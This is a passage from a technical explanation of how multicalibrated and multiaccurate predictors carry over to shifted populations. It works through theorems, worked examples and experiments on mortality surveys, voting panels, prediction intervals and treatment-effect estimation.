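| Younger non-diabetics | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% | 40% |

The errors in these four groups are the same as in the earlier example, so they cancel within each age group and among both diabetics and non-diabetics. The target has the same proportions of older patients and of diabetics as the source, and differs only in how often age and diabetes occur in each combination. A logistic regression on age and diabetes with no interaction term therefore does not distinguish the two populations and gives every case a weight of 1. Reweighting and imputation both estimate the target's risk as 0.40, the source rate.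 The true risk is 0.46, so both estimates are 0.06 too low. Adding the interaction to the propensity model would correct the reweighting estimate, and adding it to the audit class would correct the imputation estimate.

In this example Δ is 0.6, ten times the actual error. The theorem allows for scores that are off by as much as 1, but these are off by only 0.1. Since the average of Y at a given input is p\*, the second term in the proof equals

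E_source[(w − c_σ)(p\* − f)],

a product of two errors. It is small if the audit class contains nearly the right weights, and also if the predictor is already nearly right. A developer who is unsure which targets to expect therefore has good reason to start from an accurate model.

Ye and Li give a version of the theorem that also covers numerical outcomes outside the range 0 to 1. They also describe which targets an audit class covers exactly. The error in the target average is less than α divided by the source average of h if h is a nonnegative function in the class and the target contains each kind of case in proportion to h times its frequency in the source. When h is the indicator of a group, the target consists only of that group, and the source average of h is the group's share of the source. With α = 0.005, the bound is then 0.01 for a group that is half of the source and 0.10 for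 a group that is 5% of it.

Large weights also make the predictor harder to fit. In *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023), the upper limit on the number of boosting corrections grows in proportion to the largest mean square of any audit function. If the audit class includes the weights for the target with 99% from group B, this mean square is about 98, compared with 1.64 for the milder shift to 90%. The source still has only a handful of cases from B, which made the reweighted estimate noisy and now makes training harder. Kim and Kern add that imputation, like reweighting, cannot handle kinds of cases that never appear in the source.

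### Averages rather than individual scores

Kim and colleagues call the condition in their theorem multicalibration, but they explain in a footnote that it is the weaker variant, multiaccuracy, in which the audit functions depend on the inputs and not on the score. Deng and colleagues also note that multiaccuracy is enough for the result.

The theorem covers the average outcome in the target but not calibration at each score. The earlier predictor for groups G and not-G gives the right average in every mixture of the two, but its ECE is 0.4 × |g − 0.5|, where g is the share of the target in G. This is zero only at the original mix, g = 0.5. Calibration at each score can also carry over under a stronger condition on the source.

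Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) extend the approach to treatment effects in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*. They say that multiaccuracy alone guarantees control only of bias, meaning systematic error, and not of variance. They describe a trade-off with methods that use the data more efficiently when the population stays the same. They also contrast multiaccuracy with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a predictor for the worst case among many possible targets. This worst-case training can move the ideal predictor from the true averages towards more cautious values, whereas multiaccuracy leaves the true averages as the ideal.

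### Mortality in two national surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys. The source was the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults. The target was the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738 people, weighted to represent the population. Both surveys were linked to death certificates, so the researchers knew who had died within 15 years. The inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and body mass index.

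NHANES sampled demographic groups at different rates from NHIS, and the study used its data unweighted, according to Kern's 2022 conference talk *Universal Adaptability*. White people made up 43% of the source sample and 76% of the target sample, and people aged 75 or over made up 14% and 7%, respectively. The 15-year mortality rate was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target.

Age accounts for most of this gap. Applying the NHANES mortality rate in each age band to the NHIS age distribution gives about 20.6%, which removes seven of the gap's ten percentage points. The rest must have other causes, since mortality was higher in NHANES within every age band.

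The researchers compared six estimates:

- the unadjusted source rate;
- reweighting with one propensity model for the whole population;
- reweighting with a separate propensity model for each demographic group;
- imputation with a random forest trained on the source;
- imputation with the same kind of forest after an audit by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients;
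- a hybrid, in which a forest learns from source data that have already been reweighted towards the target.

They also treated each demographic group as a separate target, which is an extreme shift because everyone outside the group gets a weight of zero. The table shows the errors in percentage points, where positive numbers are overestimates. "Audited forest" is the one that Kim and colleagues call multicalibrated.

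| Target | True rate (%) | Unadjusted | Reweighted | Reweighted by group | Forest | Audited forest | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Men | 18.77 | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −0.34 | 0.11 | −1.34 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 | 5.18 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
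| Age 45–64 | 17.66 | 5.05 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.86 | −0.29 | 0.04 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −3.52 | −1.99 | −5.40 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −3.02 | 0.61 | −4.07 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 2.84 |
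| Other | 8.96 | 6.66 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 3.52 | −2.06 | 2.44 |

For the whole population, the audit cut the forest's error from 1.11 to 0.52 points, compared with 2.37 for reweighting. The hybrid had the smallest error, 0.35 points, partly because an underestimate for men offset an overestimate for women. The difference between the hybrid and the audited forest is too small to rank them, because a rate of 17.57% measured on about 20,000 people has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, even before allowing for the survey weights.

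The results by group are clearer evidence for auditing. The average absolute error across the 12 groups was 1.1 points for the audited forest, 1.7 for reweighting by group, and 2.0 to 2.1 for the other three adjusted methods. The audited forest beat the plain forest in 11 of the 12 groups and reweighting by group in seven, even though reweighting fits a new model for every group.

It did badly for people aged 18 to 24, estimating 4.0% against a true rate of 2.2%. Reweighting was almost exactly right, and even the unadjusted source rate was closer. For people aged 75 or over, the audit raised the forest's error from 0.51 to 2.19 points.

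These two failures may have the same cause. The plain forest overestimated mortality for the youngest group and underestimated it for people aged 65 to 74. A linear auditor can find a correction that rises steadily with age. Such a correction would reduce both errors, but it would also raise the scores of people over 75, which were already slightly too high. The changes in the table fit this explanation, though the study did not test it.

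The tolerance also matters because each of these two age groups makes up only about 14% of the source. An average error of two percentage points within one of them contributes 0.14 × 0.02, or about 0.003, to the population average that the auditor checks. If the algorithm's tolerance is larger than this, the error does not trigger a correction. The "other" ethnic group is even smaller, with about 310 people in the source, and chance alone could produce errors of two points there.

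The two surveys covered the same country at around the same time, so the chance of death given the inputs was probably similar in both. The study is a good test of how well the methods work on a different mix of people, but an easy test of how well they work under concept shift.

### Voting rates under amplified shifts

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues made the shift increasingly extreme. The source data were 31,319 interviews that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, collected from online panels that people had chosen to join. The outcome was whether the person had voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the inputs were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division (a region of the United States).

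The researchers first fitted a propensity model σ between the panel and a reference dataset of 20,000 people drawn from high-quality surveys. They then raised the implied weights to a power q:

w_q(x) = ((1 − σ(x)) / σ(x))^q.

At q = 1 the weights describe the estimated difference between the panel and the reference data, and larger values of q exaggerate it. At q = 3, for example, a weight of 2 becomes 8 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.125. The researchers created each target by sampling people from the panel with these weights. Because the targets came from the panel, the chance of voting given the inputs did not change, and covariate shift held by construction.

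They repeated this with three kinds of propensity model: a logistic regression with only linear terms, a logistic regression that also included pairwise interactions between inputs, and a decision tree. The propensity model determined the form of the shift, so they could test what happens when the auditor does not match that form.

The unadjusted panel rate had a large bias that grew in proportion to q under all three kinds of shift. The plain random forest's bias also grew steadily, though slowly when the shift came from a tree. Training the forest on reweighted data helped, but considerable bias remained under the logistic shifts.

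Reweighting was nearly unbiased even for extreme shifts, but its estimates had a large variance, especially under the logistic shifts. Trimming the propensity scores, which limits the influence of extreme weights, reduced the variance considerably but increased the error when the shift was extreme. Reweighting also had an advantage in the linear logistic case because the analyst's model had the right form at every intensity. Raising the weights to the power q only multiplies the logistic regression coefficients by q.

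The forest audited with ridge regression had low overall error, competitive with reweighting, and reasonable variance, though it was trained without any data from the target populations. The forest audited with decision trees did well when the shift came from a tree, but had considerable error under the logistic shifts.

### Choosing the audit class

The algorithm stops when no single tree is correlated strongly enough with the errors, even if a sum of many trees would be. This may explain the voting study's result for trees, which is surprising at first because trees are more flexible than linear functions.

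A logistic shift changes the population along many inputs at once. Its density ratio is the exponential of a weighted sum of the inputs, so a target might be somewhat older, better educated and more concentrated in certain regions. Suppose the predictor has a small error associated with each of these inputs, and in the target these errors all shift the average in the same direction. A tree with only a few splits captures one or two of the errors at a time, and each may be too weak to trigger a correction. A linear auditor can combine them in one function and detect the total. This explanation of the result is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

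A linear function only approximates the exponential ratio, closely when the weights are near 1 and less well when they vary widely. Ridge auditing therefore does not exactly meet the theorem's condition for logistic propensity models. Its success in the experiment suggests that the approximation was good enough for these inputs and shifts.

Ye and Li's simulations gave the opposite ranking, both on the curved subgroups described earlier and on shifts whose weights varied nonlinearly with two of the inputs. The two studies are consistent if performance depends on how well the auditor matches the shift, and a more flexible auditor can't make up for a poor match.

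A developer can therefore choose an audit class by asking which propensity model would describe the likely targets. If other hospitals' patients tend to be older or poorer, a linear auditor is a sensible choice. If some hospitals specialise in particular combinations, such as young patients with diabetes, the audit class needs trees or explicit interactions. A developer who expects both kinds of target could use a linear auditor and a tree together, but this would require more labelled data.

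## When calibration itself carries over to a new population

A health department that wants a mortality rate needs only a correct average, but a doctor who uses individual scores to decide on treatment needs calibration at each score. We can also ensure this using source data, but only if a weighted version of the calibration condition holds at every score. We assume covariate shift throughout.

### Weighted errors at each score

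The score f(X) depends only on the inputs, so the reweighting identity applies separately to the cases that share a score:

P_target(f = v) × E_target[Y − v | f = v] = P_source(f = v) × E_source[w(X) (Y − v) | f = v].

If the target has any cases with score v, the predictor is calibrated there exactly when

E_source[w(X) (Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0.

This is the multicalibration condition for one particular grouping function, the density ratio w. Adding up the absolute values of both sides over all scores gives the target's calibration error in terms of the source:

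ECE_target = Σ_v P_source(f = v) × | E_source[w(X) (Y − v) | f = v] |.

Roth calls a predictor α-approximately L1-multicalibrated if the sum on the right is at most α whenever a function h in the collection replaces w. If w is in the collection, the target's ECE is at most α.

The theorem of Kim, Kern and colleagues required weaker assumptions because it concerned the sum of signed errors. In that sum, errors of opposite sign at different scores can cancel, as they did in the G/not-G example.

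A collection that contains only an approximation to w still gives a bound. Roth proves that

ECE_target ≤ α + min over h of E_source | w(X) − h(X) |.

The proof splits w into h and w − h, as in the theorem on averages, but does so at each score.

If the scores are calibrated in the target, a hospital can estimate the loss from its decisions before seeing any outcomes. Suppose action a has loss ℓ(a, 1) if the event happens and ℓ(a, 0) if it does not. The hospital treats each score as a true probability and averages f(X) ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − f(X)) ℓ(a, 0) over its own patients, where a is the action its rule prescribes for each patient. Roth shows that this estimate is off by at most C × ECE, where C is the largest value of ℓ(a, 0) + ℓ(a, 1) over all actions. In the umbrella example C is 0.9, so with an ECE of 0.02 the estimated loss is within 0.018 of the true loss.

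If the loss is the share of wrong yes/no predictions, C is 1. Predicting "yes" whenever the score is at least 0.5 then gives an error rate within 2 × ECE of that of the best rule that uses only the scores.

### When calibration within groups survives

A predictor can stay calibrated on the target population overall but lose calibration within groups. Suppose the source population has equal shares of older diabetics, older non-diabetics, younger diabetics and younger non-diabetics. The risk is 0.5 for older diabetics and younger non-diabetics, and 0.3 for the other two. A constant score of 0.4 is multicalibrated on the four groups "older", "younger", "diabetic" and "non-diabetic", since the average risk in each is 0.4.

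In the target population, 80% of patients in each age group have diabetes. The overall risk is still 0.4, so the score is still calibrated. But the risk is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46 among older patients and 0.34 among younger patients, so the score has become 0.06 too low for older patients and 0.06 too high for younger ones.

The audit missed this because it checked the density ratio and the age groups separately. The reweighting identity expresses the error on a target group g as the source average of w(X) g(X) (Y − v), so the source collection must contain the product of w and g. Here w is 1.6 for diabetics and 0.4 for everyone else. Among older patients, the source average of w(X) (Y − 0.4) is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.06, which equals their error in the target.

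Roth states the same result in the other direction. If a predictor is multicalibrated on the source for every h in a collection, it is multicalibrated on the target for every h/w, with the same tolerance. Some form of multicalibration therefore always carries over to the target, though perhaps not for the groups the target's users care about.

For one collection to work on the source and every target under consideration, it must be closed under density ratios, so that multiplying any function in the collection by any target's density ratio w gives another function in the collection. If each possible target consists of a single group, the collection must contain the intersections of the groups, suitably scaled. If the targets arise from logistic propensity models, each w is the exponential of a weighted sum of the inputs. The set of all such exponentials is closed because the product of any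 two is also in the set. The linear functions that a ridge auditor searches are not closed, because a linear function times an exponential is not linear.

Closure is also hard to satisfy because it applies repeatedly. A collection that contains w must also contain w², w³ and so on. If w reaches 20 for some patients, w³ reaches 8,000.

### Ye and Li's transfer theorem

Ye and Li give bounds for averages, for multicalibration and for several sources in one theorem. Let ‖·‖ be the root mean square over the source, let w̃ be the weights an analyst might use for reweighting, and let K be an upper limit on the root mean squares of the functions involved. The first bound, written here for a predicted probability, holds for any audit function h and any scaling constant C > 0:

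| E_target[Y − f(X)] | ≤ K ( ‖w − h/C‖ + ‖h/C − w̃‖ ) + R(w̃) + α/C.

- ‖w − h/C‖ is the distance between the true density ratio and the rescaled audit function.
- ‖h/C − w̃‖ is the distance between that function and the analyst's weights.
- R(w̃) is the error the analyst would make by reweighting the source outcomes with w̃.
- α/C is the audit's tolerance after the same rescaling.

If some audit function is exactly proportional to w, one can set both h/C and w̃ equal to w, and only α/C remains.

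The second bound concerns multicalibration. Suppose the developer audits the source for every product w̃ × g, where w̃ ranges over the weights implied by a set of propensity models and g over the groups that matter in the target. The target error for every g is then at most

α + K² × (the smallest distance ‖w − w̃‖ among the available weights).

The first term is the source tolerance, and the second measures how far the best propensity model is from the true shift. Calibration at each score requires the functions g to include indicators of score bands. Without them, the result is only multiaccuracy in the target.

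Ye and Li's stated conditions limit only root mean squares, which is not enough to control the product of three functions in the proof. The bound still holds for yes/no outcomes, because the prediction errors cannot exceed 1 in size.

For such outcomes, the average absolute distance can also replace the root mean square in the first bound, which makes the bound much tighter when a few weights are very high. Suppose w is 99 for a group that makes up 1% of the source, and the closest audit function is only 50 there but equals w everywhere else. The average absolute distance is 0.01 × 49 = 0.49. The root mean square is 4.9, which makes the bound useless, since no average probability can be wrong by more than 1.

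### Several sources

The third part of the theorem covers data pooled from M sources, where source m supplies a share p_m of the cases and has its own density ratio w_m to the target. The two distances are now averages over the sources, weighted by p_m. The reweighting term is the error from weighting each source towards the target and combining the results. The last term is α × max(1/C_m), so the source that needs the most rescaling determines it.

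This part needs a stronger condition than the one Ye and Li state. They require a small error for each audit function on the pooled data, where errors from different sources can cancel. The cancellation can disappear when each source gets its own weights. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of cases, and patients are of three types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at hospital 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
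| Share at hospital 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Share in the target | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Density ratio w₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Density ratio w₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of Y − f | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.15 |

In the pooled data, each type makes up a third of the cases. The average of w₁(X) (Y − f) is (0.225 − 0.300 + 0.075)/3 = 0, and the average of w₂(X) (Y − f) is also zero. If w₁ and w₂ are the only audit functions, every term in the bound is zero. But the average error in the target is 0.0375 − 0.1 + 0.0375 = −0.025.

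The developer can fix this by auditing each hospital's data separately, so that opposite errors at different hospitals cannot cancel out. Alternatively, the developer can treat the pool as a single source and include the ratio of the target to the pool in the audit class. The first bound then applies directly.

Pooling can also give a better guarantee. Suppose the target consists of one group, which makes up 5% of one hospital's patients and 45% of the other's. With separate density ratios and α = 0.01, the last term is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the two hospitals are pooled in equal proportions, the group's share is 25% and the term falls to 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

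### Small targets need small tolerances

If the target consists of a single group, the error is guaranteed to be at most α/q, where α is the tolerance and q is the group's share of the source. For a group that makes up 5% of the source, a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.2. Lowering that bound to 0.02 would take a tolerance of 0.001.

The amplification does occur and is not just a weakness of the proof. A group that makes up 5% of the source population and has an average error of 0.2 contributes only 0.01 to the source average, so it passes the audit. The same calculation applies to the ECE if the audit uses Roth's L1 measure.

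The number of labelled cases this requires depends on how the audit treats small groups. Ye and Li's finite-data bound divides by √q rather than q. With q = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 and a perfect auditor, the bound is 0.02/√0.05, or about 0.09, instead of 0.2. A guarantee of 0.02 then needs a tolerance of about 0.0022, compared with 0.001 when dividing by q. At their rate of 1/α², this is roughly 200,000 cases instead of a million, leaving out constants.

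Controlling the ECE takes more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives a rate of 1/ε³ for an error that weights each group's ECE by the group's size, so the same division by q applies. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the worst-case requirement from about a million cases to about a billion.

A developer who knew in advance that the target would be this group could recalibrate on its members. Estimating one event frequency to within 0.02 takes about 2,500 members, and finding that many takes about 50,000 source cases. Most of the additional cases are needed because the developer must prepare for many possible targets at once.

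Checking a finished predictor also takes many cases, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a lower bound on how many are needed.

Estimating the multicalibration error to within ε can take more than √d/(90ε²) cases, where d measures the richness of the collection of groups. The bound applies when ε is at most 1/1200, and it holds even for a predictor that gives everyone the same score. With d = 100 and ε = 0.0008, the bound is about 170,000 cases.

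### A near-optimal predictor for every target

With a rich enough collection, multicalibration guarantees accuracy as well as calibration. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove that a multicalibrated predictor then has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every covariate-shifted target. Let m be the number of different scores the predictor gives, and let γ be a small number. Their Theorem 2.3 has three main conditions:

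- Closure: the collection H is closed under the density ratios of all the targets considered, and under rescaling and adding constants.
- Weak learning: take any target and any set of inputs that covers more than a share γ/m of it. If the true probabilities p\* beat the best constant prediction on that set by more than γ in squared error, some function in H also beats it by more than γ.
- Tolerance: for every h in H with values between −1 and 1, the source average of (E[h(X) (Y − v) | f = v])² over the scores v is at most γ⁶/(256m²).

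The predictor's squared error on any of the targets is then at most 3γ above that of p\*.

The reason lies in a result by Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*. Consider the cases with score v in a calibrated predictor, and suppose some function h predicts their outcomes better than the constant v, lowering the squared error by γ. Expanding the squares shows that

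γ = 2 E[h(X) (Y − v) | f = v] − E[(h(X) − v)² | f = v],

so h must have an average product with the errors of at least γ/2. An exactly multicalibrated predictor has no such h. By the weak-learning condition, p\* cannot beat the constant v by more than γ either, except on scores too rare to matter much. The true probabilities are therefore nearly constant among cases with the same score, and the score is close to them.

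The required tolerance is extremely small, about 6 × 10⁻¹³ with ten scores and γ = 0.05. This is a squared quantity, and its square root, which is comparable to an ECE, is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Meeting this tolerance guarantees an excess squared error of at most 0.15, while a constant score of 0.5 never has an excess above 0.25. By the lower bound above, estimating the multicalibration error that precisely could take about 180 billion cases with d = 100.

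The sixth power arises because the proof converts the squared measure to an absolute one, moves it to the target, and converts it back. The proof also omits a factor of W², where W is an upper bound on w. It applies the transfer argument to functions between −1 and 1, but multiplying such a function by w can take it outside that range. Dividing the product by W repairs the argument, but the tolerance must then be W² times smaller. If the target is a group making up 5% of the source, W is 1/0.05 = 20 and the tolerance must be 400 times smaller.

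### Learning the true probabilities directly

An objection to this theorem is that a collection rich enough to meet its conditions is also rich enough to learn p\* itself. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a result that supports this objection: multicalibration on a collection guarantees optimal predictions if and only if the collection satisfies their weak-learning condition. Their multicalibration algorithm is also a boosting algorithm for learning p\*. It fits an ordinary regression to the cases at each score, replaces the scores with the fitted values, rounds them and repeats until the squared error stops falling.

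A predictor close to p\* also transfers without any mention of multicalibration. Its excess squared error on the target is

E_target[(f − p\*)²] = E_source[w(X) (f − p\*)²] ≤ W × (its excess squared error on the source).

If the source excess is 0.001 and W is 20, the target excess is at most 0.02. This argument does not require closure or a sixth power. When p\* can be learned from the available data, multicalibration is one way to learn it, and the transfer follows from accuracy alone.

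Multicalibration is more useful when the collection is modest and p\* cannot be learned. Roth's bound on the target's ECE only requires the collection to contain a good approximation to w, and it does not involve weak learning. A modest collection can also guarantee a limited form of accuracy. Suppose the developer has a class of simple models, such as linear risk scores, and audits the source for w and for w times each model. If the L1 errors are all at most ε, the expansion above shows that the predictor's squared error on the target is at most 4ε higher than that of any model in the class. With linear risk scores, these models include the best linear score the target hospital could have fitted to its own outcomes.

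Globus-Harris and colleagues show that multicalibration on H implies multicalibration on another class if H is a weak learner relative to that class. Roughly, this condition means that whenever a model in the other class improves on a constant, some function in H does too. A predictor that is multicalibrated on H then also does at least as well as the best model in the other class.

The number of groups in the collection is a poor measure of how useful these guarantees are. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the base rate is approximately multicalibrated even on a very large number of randomly chosen groups. If the target is one of those groups, the constant score will be calibrated there but uninformative. The groups need to differ in ways related to the outcome.

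### Simulated shifts that nobody coded in advance

Ye and Li's simulated shifts, on which tree auditors did much better than constant or linear ones, tested a modest audit on targets that did not match any group it had been given. They built the targets mainly from two of the continuous inputs, Z₁ and Z₂, after standardising them. Three targets were subgroups:

- cases where the product Z₁Z₂ was unusually large in either direction;
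- the fifth of cases with the lowest values of Z₁Z₂;
- the 15% of cases with the highest values of 0.5|Z₁| + 0.3Z₂² + 0.2|Z₁Z₂|.

The other three were weighted versions of the whole population. One gave each case a weight proportional to exp(0.4Z₂²), which favours values of Z₂ far from zero. Another combined several curved terms with the two demographic variables, and the third concentrated on a small region around Z₁ = 1.2 and Z₂ = −1. Ye and Li limited the raw weights to between 0.1 and 10 so that a few cases could not dominate.

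Ye and Li did not report calibration at each score on the targets, so the experiment tests the theorem's bound on averages more directly than its bound on multicalibration.

The design of the simulation explains much of the trees' advantage. The simulated outcome includes the term −0.5(Z₂² − 1), which a linear starting model cannot represent. In the source, this term averages zero and is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so a linear auditor applied to the whole population cannot detect it. Under the weights exp(0.4Z₂²), limited as above, the average of Z₂² rises from 1 to about 2.2. The missing term then averages about −0.6, so the linear model's predictions are too high by about 0.6 on average. A tree can split off the high and low values of Z₂ and correct the predictions there using source data alone.

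## Intervals, treatment effects and survival times

The reweighting identity holds for any function of the inputs and the outcome, so the argument for averages also works for errors other than Y − f(X). With a different error function, a developer can fit other quantities on the source, such as a range that contains the outcome 90% of the time, and use them on an unseen target. Deng and colleagues work out the general case in *HappyMap*.

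### Other kinds of error

Let s(f(X), Y) be any function that averages zero when the prediction is right. Deng and colleagues require that

| E[c(f(X), X) s(f(X), Y)] | ≤ α, for every c in the audit class.

Setting s = f − Y gives multicalibration, or multiaccuracy if c depends only on the inputs. By the same argument as for averages, the target average of s has absolute value at most α + d · max|s|, where d is the average distance between the density ratio w and the closest audit function.

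The fitting algorithm looks for a function c whose average product with s exceeds α, and subtracts a small multiple of c from the predictor. Deng and colleagues prove that it stops under three conditions:

- The mean square of every audit function is at most some number B.
- There is a loss whose slope, as the prediction changes, is s. Its average has a lower limit, and the slope of that average changes by at most 2κ per unit of prediction.
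- Moving a prediction back into its allowed range never increases the loss.

A correction of size η lowers the average loss by at least ηα − κη²B. With η = α/(2κB), this bound is α²/(4κB), so the corrections must end. (The paper has a 2 instead of the 4, which is an arithmetic slip.) For half the squared error, κ is 1/2. Correcting a gap δ in a group with share m then lowers the loss by mδ²/2, which matches the earlier calculation for the original boosting algorithm.

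### Prediction intervals

Suppose a hospital wants an upper bound q(X) on each patient's length of stay that holds for a share τ of patients. The error function is

s = 1{Y ≤ q(X)} − τ,

where the first term is 1 if the bound holds and 0 if it does not. Its average is the bound's coverage minus τ. The matching loss charges τ for each day by which the stay exceeds the bound and 1 − τ for each day by which it falls short. Since s is never larger than 1 in size, the general argument gives

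| P_target(Y ≤ q(X)) − τ | ≤ α + β,

where β is the smallest root mean square distance between w and an audit function. Deng and colleagues state this result for lower bounds, which work the same way.

Suppose τ = 0.9 and the source is half group A, whose stays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, and half group B, whose stays are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days. A single bound of 16 days covers everyone in A and 80% of B, or 90% overall. In a target where only 10% of patients belong to A, the same bound covers 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

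An audit of the source can find this error. The average of s is +0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, so the average weighted by the density ratios, 0.2 and 1.8, is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. If the audit class contains both w and the constant 1, and the tolerance is zero, coverage must be 90% in both the source and the target, and therefore in each group. The bounds then become 9 days for A and 18 for B, which cover 90% of any mixture of the two.

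If the closest audit function has weights of 0.25 and 1.75 instead, β is 0.05. With α = 0.01, coverage in the target is guaranteed to be between 84% and 96%.

For a two-sided 90% interval, the developer can fit a 5% bound and a 95% bound. Each bound has its own error, so the same α and β guarantee only 78% coverage, provided the two bounds do not cross. Deng and colleagues also describe a single-bound method, in which the developer takes any ordinary prediction h(X) and fits a 90% upper bound to the distance |Y − h(X)|. If the audit achieves the same α and β, this method guarantees 84% coverage.

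The extra assumption is that the outcome has a continuous distribution, with a limit on its density at any input. Without this assumption, a tiny change in the prediction bound can change coverage abruptly. For example, if a hospital records stays in whole days, and 85% of similar patients leave within six days and 93% within seven, no fixed bound covers exactly 90% of them.

The guarantee concerns only average coverage, which even a useless bound can achieve. For example, a bound that is infinite for a random 90% of patients and below zero for the rest has exactly 90% coverage. A stricter condition, multivalidity, requires the right coverage among patients who receive the same bound, much as calibration requires the right frequency at each score. HappyMap can enforce it by adding indicators for ranges of q(X) to the audit class, though Deng and colleagues warn that the intervals may become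 much longer. They also prove that, under conditions on how outcomes are distributed near the bound, the basic correction does little harm to a good starting bound, whose mean squared distance from the ideal bound grows by at most an unspecified constant factor.

The main alternative is conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out labelled cases. Its usual guarantee holds for any number of cases but assumes that new cases come from the same population. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift, but Deng and colleagues point out that this version needs the exact density ratio. HappyMap needs only an audit function close to the ratio, but its coverage is only approximate.

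*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) also handles a whole class of shifts at once. Its intervals have at least the stated coverage on every target whose density ratio is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. The guarantee has no tolerance α, but the method solves a new regression problem for each new case. For richer classes of shifts, exact coverage is impossible, so the method estimates the coverage error instead.

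### Treatment effects

A treatment effect is harder to predict than an outcome because nobody observes it directly. A patient who takes a drug has some outcome Y(1), and the outcome without the drug, Y(0), remains unknown. Kern and colleagues estimate the average effect among patients with the same inputs:

effect(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Their basic method has four steps:

1. Split the source data in two.
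2. On the first part, fit one outcome model to the treated patients and another to the untreated patients.
3. On the second part, audit each model for multiaccuracy, using treated patients for the first model and untreated patients for the second.
4. Subtract the second model's prediction from the first's.

Without the audit, this procedure is known as a T-learner. The audit has to handle two shifts, because treated patients may differ from the source population as well as from the target. Suppose groups A and B are equally common in the source, and doctors treat 80% of A but only 20% of B. Group A then makes up 80% of the treated patients. If 10% of the target population is from A, the density ratios for the treated model are 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for A and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for B. For the untreated model, they are 0.5 and 1.125.

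If the audit class contains the right ratios, each model's average error in the target is at most α, so the error in the estimated average effect is at most 2α. The same bound holds for a group's contribution to that error if the class also contains the products of the ratios and the group's indicator. Both bounds concern averages, and Kern and colleagues do not study whether the predicted effects are calibrated.

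The extra assumptions come from causal inference. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. There must also be no hidden confounding, meaning that among patients with identical records, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.

Kern and colleagues also state that, without the second assumption, a suitable audit class makes the average effect correct despite hidden confounding. This cannot be true in general. Suppose a drug has no effect and half the patients are frail, but the records do not show which ones. Frail patients recover 20% of the time and the others 80%, and doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Recovery is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% among treated patients and 68% among untreated ones. Predictions of 0.32 and 0.68 pass every audit, since the auditor cannot tell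 which patients are frail, and the drug appears to lower recovery by 36 percentage points.

### Simulated effects under unknown shifts

In their main simulation, Kern and colleagues gave each patient ten normally distributed inputs and a true effect of 3X₁ + 5X₂. Patients with high X₁ and X₂, whose effects are largest, were more common in the target, and the intensity of this shift varied from 0 to 2. They trained random forests on between 500 and 5,000 cases and audited them by ridge regression on another 500 source cases. For comparison, they used a causal forest, a strong method designed for treatment effects. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated effects, averaged over 25 runs. "Reweighted" means a T-learner trained with weights estimated from the target's inputs.

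| Training cases | Shift | T-learner | Reweighted | Audited | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 23.7 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 22.5 | 39.1 |
| 500 | 2 | 40.2 | 24.5 | 22.7 | 54.0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

With 500 training cases, auditing nearly halved the error under the strongest shift and beat reweighting, even though reweighting had access to the target's inputs. Part of this gain may come from extra data, since the audited model used 1,000 labelled cases and the plain T-learner used 500. Extra data is a less plausible explanation with 5,000 training cases, where auditing still lowered the error from 18.6 to 14.4. The causal forest had a lower error than either model at that size, so auditing is mainly useful when data are scarce and the shift is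 strong.

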